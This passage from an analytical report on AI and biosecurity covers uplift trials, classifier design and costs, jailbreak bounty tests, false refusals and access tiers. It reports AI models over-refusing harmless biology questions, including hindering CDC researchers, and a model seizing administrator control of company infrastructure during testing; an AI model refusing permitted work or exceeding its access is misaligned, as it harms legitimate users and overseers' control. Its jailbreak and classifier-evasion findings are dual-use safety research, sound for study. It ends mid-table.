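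The point about know-how is the strongest, because money usually achieves less on a problem that companies have mostly solved. The argument that there will be a warning is much weaker. A failed attack might provide one, but the first successful attack could start an epidemic, and withdrawing a model would not stop a disease that was already spreading.

Events since he wrote have supported his ranking. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of the model gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face. Publicly reported incidents in biology have been less serious. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* says that Anthropic reported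 in September 2026 that some users had got around its biological safeguards, but Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. The difference may be partly because companies detect a rogue agent on their own network more easily than a patient attacker among millions of customers.

Stealing model weights may also be getting easier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could take over a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A setup error had placed the model inside the network from the start, so the test did not show that it could break in. But if such attacks become cheap, AI companies will need better defences around their weights.

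Protecting a model's weights is also a biological safeguard, because a thief who has them can run the model without classifiers or identity checks. A company that neglects security may therefore waste everything it spent on those protections. Stein-Perlman adds that some of the same measures would help against tampering with training data and against models that misbehave inside the company. Because spending on these measures serves several purposes, it makes little sense to ask whether the money belongs to biosecurity or to another budget. OpenAI's delays to GPT-6 Astra likewise had two purposes, to strengthen protections against cyber misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

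This reply does not justify every safeguard. A classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology won't stop a thief or reveal that a model is pursuing its own aims, so companies have to justify it by the biological harm it prevents. Stein-Perlman's argument would support cutting classifiers at a company where they already work so well that more spending would achieve little, and where the savings could fund useful work on security or alignment. The second condition is harder to meet when the savings come from staff rather than computing power, because a virologist who writes test questions cannot take over the defence of a data centre.

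Companies also differ in how well they meet the first condition. Stein-Perlman thought in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their misuse safeguards. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own, and he found xAI's claims dubious. A company in xAI's position could not justify cutting safeguard spending on the grounds that the industry knows how to build classifiers, because it would first have to build good ones itself.

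### Laboratory accidents

Most discussion of AI and biology concerns people who mean to cause harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman (GovAI, August 2026), argues that policymakers should pay more attention to biosafety, the prevention of accidents and other unintended harm. Accidents have long happened in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. AI is now helping more people attempt more ambitious experiments, and some of them will work in what the paper calls a grey zone of hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials without proper training or oversight, usually with harmless intentions.

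The number of accidents depends on how many risky experiments people do and how often they go wrong. If AI doubled the number of experiments and the newcomers were as careful as everyone else, accidents would double. If the newcomers had three times the usual accident rate, accidents would quadruple. Established institutions are not always careful either. The US Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad for years, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, and the authorities have discovered unlicensed laboratories only by chance.

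Sudarshan and Hersman propose a shared register of accidents and near misses involving AI. They also propose containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules for when an experiment must stop for review. They want insurers, investors and research funders to consider biosafety before committing money, and AI companies to require proof of biosafety training or certification before giving someone access to a model with high-risk biological abilities.

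They do not propose this as a replacement for measures against deliberate attacks. Accidents are more frequent but usually less severe, while an attacker can choose a pathogen and a place of release to do as much damage as possible. To justify taking money from model safeguards, someone would have to show that accidents among AI-assisted newcomers cause more expected harm than deliberate misuse, even counting the rare attack that kills millions, and that an AI company's money could prevent those accidents. Laboratories, their funders and governments control most of what happens in the lab, and US policy already holds laboratories and funders responsible. When the government issued new rules on high-risk research in July 2026, the director of the National Institutes of Health said that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting it, according to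 Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Model safeguards already reduce some of the risk from untrained hobbyists who mean no harm. A classifier that blocks detailed help with a dangerous pathogen blocks it for them too, and they may be more likely than terrorists to give up and do something else. The certification that Sudarshan and Hersman want from AI companies also depends on safeguards, because a company can require proof of training only if it has an access tier reserved for users who provide it.

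## How much language models add to the risk

Nobody can safely test whether models help people make biological weapons, so researchers measure how much models help with harmless work that needs similar skills. Some tests only score a model's answers to questions. Others measure what people can do with a model's help, at a computer or in a laboratory. Models have helped novices a lot with computer tasks but have made little measurable difference in the laboratory, though the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Researchers have much less evidence about trained scientists.

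### Knowledge tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the Active Site trial's authors.

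A low score on such a test is fairly good evidence that a model can't give expert help, and companies used to rely on low scores to rule out danger. A high score is harder to interpret, because whoever wrote the question has already noticed what matters about the failed experiment and described it in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to do that alone, judge whether the model's advice is right, and then carry it out.

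Some newer tests come closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

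Unlike an expert, a novice usually could not supply such a hint, so the same model may help the expert more. However, the test is small, and the company that produced it ran each agent only once per task. The test also scores answers against the laboratory's actual decisions, which may not have been the only sensible choices.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured what novices could do with models on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without models. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task, either with models or without. Participants had up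 to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with model access could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison favours the novices somewhat, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

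The multiplier also doesn't show how low the scores were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, puts average accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them. These rounded figures don't quite reproduce the ratio of 4.16, but they suggest that novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong. The models often did better on their own, so the participants could have got more out of them.

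Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is a poor result for the safeguards of early 2025 but weak evidence about later ones, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its stronger biological classifiers.

On the long virology task, the researchers gave the novices the key scientific paper, which probably left less for a model to add. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort and exaggerated the model's benefit, but this seems unlikely to account for a fourfold difference. Models clearly help novices answer hard biology questions, though the study did not test whether they help novices do experiments.

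### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI's effects on biology, tested how language models affect novices' laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

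The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus, which together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Two further tasks tested basic liquid handling and the measurement of genetic material. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the kind of help that classifiers are meant to block.

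Four people with access to language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have given it the higher rate. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

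The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, because a trial of this size would very probably have detected a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%.

People with models did better on most smaller measures of progress. In their group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% in the other group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended regularly, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, though the researchers made several such comparisons and one could look significant by chance. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the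 work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without.

To make better use of these partial results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which gives a range of plausible effects and the probability of each. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The same analysis estimated that models made completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, far less than the near tripling we would get by multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks. The researchers chose this method after seeing how few people had succeeded, so its results are weaker evidence than those of a planned analysis.

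The participants' task was easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. They were given a laboratory and materials, some of their work was simplified, and they never had to combine the steps into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and they could not study between sessions or get help from other people. A determined group could take longer and divide the work.

Sentinel Bio funded the trial with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither controlled the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a convenient one afterwards.

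### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Biologists have long argued about how much of their work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. If most novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, better answers from a model will not help them much. The Active Site result seemed to support this view. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands.

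*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the SecureBio and RAND analysis found that wrong advice was also to blame. The researchers studied participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis found that 56 participants with access to models requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, which made it look as though the rest had failed at the bench.

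Many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces, and some then used them. Only 29 people made their final attempt with a combination of pieces and method that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those with a workable plan and 21% of the 56. If the other 31 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been the most able in the laboratory.

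The mistakes were hard for novices to spot. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

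The cell-growing result also counts against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument. The researchers expected this task to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet-only group completed it. Practical skill is still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable assembly plan failed. But wrong advice held back many others, and developers can correct it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the study and handle badly written questions better. Their study doesn't show how many more novices would succeed with the better advice.

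### What forecasters made of the result

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices in the Active Site trial would complete the core tasks. All 77 made their predictions before they knew the trial's outcome.

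| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, predicted the result least accurately, although the groups were too small to rule out chance. Experts may forget how hard their work is for a beginner. If so, fears about novices that rest on specialists' intuition deserve somewhat less weight.

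The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. After they learned the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, which brought the median down to 0.2%. The result had surprised most of them, but they did not consider it strong evidence about the danger of an outbreak.

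Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, a little more than double the original estimate. The risk presumably rose less than fivefold because many outbreaks would not involve novices with models, and because an attacker has to do much more than these laboratory tasks.

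Even so, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would be serious. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, it would add 400 expected deaths in a year. Not all of that increase would come directly from the models, since forecasters might also take such a result as a sign that AI was becoming more dangerous in other ways. They also did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

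These estimates show how informed people would respond to new evidence, but they are a weak basis for deciding how much to spend on safeguards. The forecasters disagreed by a factor of at least 200 about the current risk, and most had just overestimated how much models would help. They could also underestimate how much newer models would help, because scores on AI tests have often risen faster than forecasters expected.

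### Trained users and well-resourced groups

A state weapons programme can teach its staff basic techniques without a model, but a model might still save it time, suggest better designs or provide expertise its staff lack. Some critics of the Active Site trial think this matters more than novice uplift, because people already close to success need less help to reach it.

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 100,000 to 1.4 in 100,000, and a skilled group's chance from 1% to 1.2%. The novice's chance rises by 40% and the skilled group's by only 20%, but the skilled group's increase is 500 times as large in absolute terms. For models to add as much risk through novices as through skilled groups, novices would have to make 500 times as many attempts. Skilled people who want to cause mass harm are rare, but a small proportional uplift for them could still matter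 more than a large one for novices.

Most of the direct evidence on trained users comes from AI developers' system cards, the reports they publish about their own models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described trials in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for virology work and for a catastrophic biological scenario. Experts with models scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that access to Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled experts' scores on a written virus-reconstruction task.

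Anthropic reported both results about its own products, and outsiders can't easily check the grading because the tasks are sensitive. Its interests could bias the results either way, since a high score makes expensive safeguards harder to avoid but also advertises a capable model. The bigger problem is that the trials graded written plans, and one mistake can make a high-scoring plan fail in the laboratory.

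OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 included 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that experts benefit more from a model. Experts might benefit more because they ask better questions and recognise more wrong answers.

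Models also have weaknesses that even an expert user may not overcome. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 43.8% on a test of correcting laboratory protocols, below an expert score of 54%. When Lee and colleagues tested AI agents on biological design tools, giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably improve their work. They concluded that even experts might struggle to predict which information would help an agent.

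Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which also found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. AI is therefore most likely to help a skilled group with planning and analysis, where the written trials found a benefit. It is still unknown whether better plans would let such a group make a more dangerous pathogen or only reach the same result sooner.

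### What would settle the question

Neither the Active Site trial nor high test scores can replace a trial of experts using current models. Participants in the Active Site trial often failed because they could not recognise wrong advice. Experienced biologists would probably recognise more of it, and newer models give less of it. High test scores are not enough because the novices in 2025 gained little in the laboratory, even with access to models that outscored most virologists on written tests.

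The most useful next experiment would repeat the trial with late-2026 models and include experienced biologists as well as novices. It would need three groups at each level of experience: one with only the internet, one with models that have safeguards, and one with the same models without safeguards. Comparing the first and third groups would measure uplift. Comparing the second and third would measure how much of that uplift the safeguards prevent, which a study with only the usual two groups cannot do.

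The trial would also have to be larger. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a standard calculation gives about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Fewer people would be enough if they had more than eight weeks and more of them finished. The experts would need a different task, such as redesigning a harmless organism in a way that none of them had tried. Independent judges would record how long they took and how often they failed.

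Staff for more trials would be harder to find than money, because the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR, less than the estimated $2.9 million cost of one leading set of written biology tests. Most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model for the same participants would be fairly cheap. Trials with experts would be harder to run, because few suitable participants are available and researchers would have to define success for work that nobody has done before.

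METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from companies' release schedules, because four new leading models came out during the first trial. A company that keeps a model on its own servers could release it, then strengthen the safeguards if the next trial found a large uplift. That would be reasonable only if the risk in the meantime were low and the stronger safeguards were already built.

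## What classifiers and monitoring cost and prevent

Classifiers are some of the easiest safeguards to strengthen after a worrying test result, because a company can retrain them or make them stricter without changing the model they protect. But they have to run every time a customer uses the model, so their computing cost grows with sales, and many of their mistakes affect customers who meant no harm.

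### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a list of rules in ordinary language, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) calls a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons permitted topics such as school chemistry and common medicines, and restricted others, such as purifying controlled chemicals. The permitted topics are meant to limit false refusals by teaching the classifier that a question isn't dangerous just because it mentions a chemical.

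The researchers turned the rules into training data by having a language model without safety training write requests on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded these examples, used a model to generate attacks of known types, and added harmless text from contractors. They then trained language models on all of this data to score how likely a text was to be harmful.

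An input classifier scores each customer request. If the request passes, the main model starts to answer, and after every word or part of a word, an output classifier updates its estimate of how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate rises above a threshold, the answer stops. A lower threshold stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones, so the researchers chose the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping false refusals under fixed limits.

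OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a small, fast classifier that picks out content about biology and a reasoning model that then compares that content directly with the company's written policy. OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but it found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than this kind of reasoning.

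Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on its chat service, far too much for a product. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. With broader rules that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

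### Why two checks can cost less than one

The 2025 system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, so it could miss a danger that was clear only from reading both together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that scores each answer in the context of the request. The new classifier more than halved the rate of serious failures in testing, but used 50% more computing power than the two it replaced.

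They reduced the compute needed by running a lighter check first and using the heavier one only on conversations it flagged. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 conversations arrive, and the heavier check uses 100 units of compute per conversation while the lighter one uses 1. Running the heavier check on everything would use 100,000 units. If the lighter check screens everything and passes on only the 50 most suspicious conversations, it uses 1,000 units and the heavier check uses 5,000, which lowers the average from 100 units per conversation to 6.

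The cheap check can flag many harmless conversations because the expensive check decides whether to refuse them. If 49 of those 50 conversations are harmless and the expensive check clears 48 of them, customers get one false refusal instead of 49. But a dangerous conversation that the cheap check misses never reaches the expensive one. If the cheap check flags 95% of dangerous conversations and the expensive one recognises 90% of those, together they stop 85.5%.

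The average cost per conversation is the cost of the cheap classifier, plus the share of conversations sent to the expensive classifier multiplied by its cost. In the researchers' initial two-stage version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and sent on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounted for most of that, so the next step was to make it cheaper.

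To do this, the researchers reused work that the main model had already done. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A "linear probe" multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harm. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word or part of a word, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe therefore adds almost no computation, and in the final system it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. That cut average computation from 43% of what that classifier would use on all traffic to about 5.5%, a further eightfold reduction.

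The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so the final score for a suspicious conversation combines the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The table gives the results for each version.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
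| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The large improvement in Anthropic's final classifier system was in how much computing it needs. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% if the system protected Claude Opus 4. It also describes the system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original, but that comparison uses the 0.38-point figure from the 2025 chemical-weapons classifier. The 2026 paper gives 0.073% for the older design, which makes the drop about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

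### What the adversarial tests found

Anthropic tests its classifiers by paying outsiders to break them. In the 2025 test, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No single attack obtained all ten answers, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. But the prototype tested refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test showed that strong protection was possible but not whether customers would tolerate it. Anthropic later reported one universal jailbreak against its first-generation classifiers, found in a bounty programme.

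Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. The most successful participant in 2025 got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needed ten such answers and had an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. A real attacker's chance would be higher because they could try again after a refusal. A universal jailbreak would raise the chance to nearly 100%.

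Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer added, using a sample of the participants' prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training only reduced that to 14%, while adding an input classifier reduced it to 2% and an output classifier to 0.5%. People had written these prompts to defeat a guarded model, so refusal training probably works better against less determined users.

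Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get past the 2026 system. They found one serious failure, a technique that obtained substantial answers to more than five of the eight questions, but no technique that worked on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but Anthropic ran the tests and used language models to grade the answers.

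The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, but that isn't enough to show that it is stronger than the older ones. At the oldest design's failure rate, we would expect 3.7 serious failures, and would see one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The test better supports the more modest claim that Anthropic cut the computation its classifiers use by more than 95% without making them much weaker.

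A system that survives a bounty programme can still be broken. Participants in the programme for the earlier two-stage version also found no technique that worked fully on every question, but expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A well-funded group might manage the same, but a novice working alone probably could not unless an expert published the technique.

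A technique that defeats a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two of the techniques that Cunningham and colleagues tried lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Novices in the Active Site trial already had trouble recognising wrong advice, so worse answers would hinder them further. An attacker may still find a technique that reduces answer quality less.

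### Who gets the false refusals

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a company that handles 100 million requests refuses 50,000 of them. Very few people ask for help with a biological weapon, so nearly all of those 50,000 would be harmless. The refusals would also affect some users more than others. If 1% of all requests concerned biology and every refusal fell on that 1%, the classifier would block one biology request in 20. A biologist who sent 20 a day would be refused about once a day, while a lawyer might never be refused. If the refusals all fell on virology, and virology made up 0.1% of requests, the classifier would block half of them.

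Anthropic's researchers have found some unevenness in false refusals. In 2025, false refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. In 2026, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, even though the researchers had set them all to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations.

The 0.05% figure comes from one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose classifiers targeted a narrow set of weapons topics. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5, a more capable model released in mid-2026, covered a much wider range of topics. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that they were "stricter than would be ideal". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic accepted the extra false refusals because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocked requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology,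 so the user may get a weaker answer instead of none.

A small independent test by seconds0.pages.dev in June 2026 found that Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. It blocked 73% of those on virology and all of those on high-school biology, but none on mathematics or philosophy. Anthropic has since greatly reduced Fable's blocking of biology questions. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected user complaints about similar refusals, including one from a doctor who had asked about open questions in cancer research.

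The problem persisted in September. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which two researchers asked several models about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert in the method scored the best two open-weight answers at 85% and the Opus 5 answer at 75%. The test used only one question and one judge, but it shows how easily a scientist can switch to another model. A person with bad intentions could do the same, so such a refusal can inconvenience researchers while preventing very little.

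The most serious case involved a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who needed information about a pathogen during the outbreak. The same investigation found that OpenAI's executives were reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the company's models. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed an access programme for biologists with the US government. This programme could prevent some of the harm.

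None of these reports measures how much research was lost or delayed, but they show that the burden depends at least as much on how much biology a company decides to restrict as on how accurately the classifier applies the rules.

### What companies say they spend

Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that, for some of Anthropic's models, biological classifiers account for "close to 5% of total inference costs," the costs of running a model for its users. OpenAI reports devoting as much as 16% of "total compute" to safety reasoning in some launches before October 2025.

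The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable as measures of biosecurity spending, although OpenAI's is about three times as large. Amodei's figure is for biological classifiers alone, while OpenAI uses its safety reasoning for images, video and self-harm as well as biology. OpenAI's 16% is also the top of a range. It often launches a model with stricter policies and more computing for safety, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. OpenAI also doesn't define "total compute", which may not mean the same thing as Anthropic's inference costs.

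Sharma and colleagues' 23.7% is added to the cost of the unguarded model, so it equals about 19% of the combined bill. Anthropic's more recent estimate of about 1% is for one large model. A classifier that costs 1 unit per conversation adds 1% to the cost of a model that costs 100 units and 5% to one that costs 20. Amodei's 5% could therefore be right for a smaller model, or for one that still used an older classifier.

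These percentages leave out the cost of staff who write the rules, test the system and investigate accounts, and of any business the company loses. But the computing cost alone is large enough to be worth reducing. For a company that spent $2 billion a year on inference, 5% would be $100 million and 1% would be $20 million. The $80 million difference would more than pay for the fivefold increase in DNA screening staff that IFP wants.

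### Bans, investigations and the police

A single request that looks innocent can be part of a dangerous project, so companies also investigate accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its investigators start from automatic alerts, outside tips or public information and work out what a user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

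Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including five in biology. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that users hid their locations and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which could have been legitimate research. Anthropic closed the accounts because the users were doing sensitive work and hiding these details. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company's warning that sophisticated users exploit biology's legitimate purposes to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'".

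These cases show that investigators can act on evidence a classifier would not have, such as a false location, but not that Anthropic stopped an attack. None of the biology cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, perhaps because those models had stronger safeguards or were available for less of the period.

A person banned from one company's models can turn to another's. The police or a health authority can find out who the person is and what is in the laboratory, so referring the case to them may prevent harm that a ban would only displace. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". In *Anthropic report*, a commentary on the biology cases, the physician Gounder (2026) points out that no law required the company to block the users.

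A mistaken referral to the authorities would harm an innocent scientist far more than a false refusal. Suppose a company investigates 5,000 flagged accounts, five of which belong to dangerous people. If its investigators identify four of the five and wrongly suspect 1% of everyone else, they will have 54 suspects, 50 of them innocent. Companies therefore need stronger evidence for a referral than for a ban, and they need to agree with the authorities in advance on what that evidence is. Otherwise, staff who find a real threat may lose days deciding whom to tell.

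Investigating refusals also takes time. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 50,000 refusals in the earlier example, they would need about 8,300 hours, roughly a year's work for four people. A company can reduce this work by reviewing only accounts with repeated or unusually serious flags, but a patient user may then escape notice.

### What a classifier cannot stop

Even on a company's own service, classifiers and account monitoring do little to stop a malicious expert who asks the same questions as legitimate colleagues, because the danger lies in how the expert plans to use the answers. Blocking all such questions would deny answers to the colleagues as well.

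A classifier trained on ordinary language may also fail to recognise danger in biological data. A protein sequence is written as a string of letters, and people need specialised tools to predict what the protein does. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 language models 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. They used prediction software to judge whether each resulting sequence resembled a working, toxic protein. Depending on the model, 0% to 50.7% of the requests produced a sequence that passed this test. When the researchers asked language models to pick out those sequences, the best one recognised only 17.5%.

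They then trained a small classifier on top of a biomedical text model and used it to screen the requests. This reduced the share of requests that produced a worrying sequence to 0.5% or less for every model. The results are computer predictions, since nobody made the proteins. They also concern toxins, which don't spread from person to person as viruses do. Still, a specialised classifier like this could catch requests that a company's general classifier misses.

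## Access tiers for verified researchers

A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask a model the same question about a virus, and a classifier that uses only the text cannot distinguish between them. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect people against. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls such requests the grey zone, because whether they are harmful depends on who is asking and why. Users can describe their jobs and purposes in the conversation, but an attacker can lie about both. Access tiers rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity document, a post at a research institute or a biosafety certificate.

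### Matching permissions to risk

A company first has to decide which requests need a check. SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, sorts biology into three categories and recommends a rule for each.

| Category | What it covers | Who should get an answer | Test questions |
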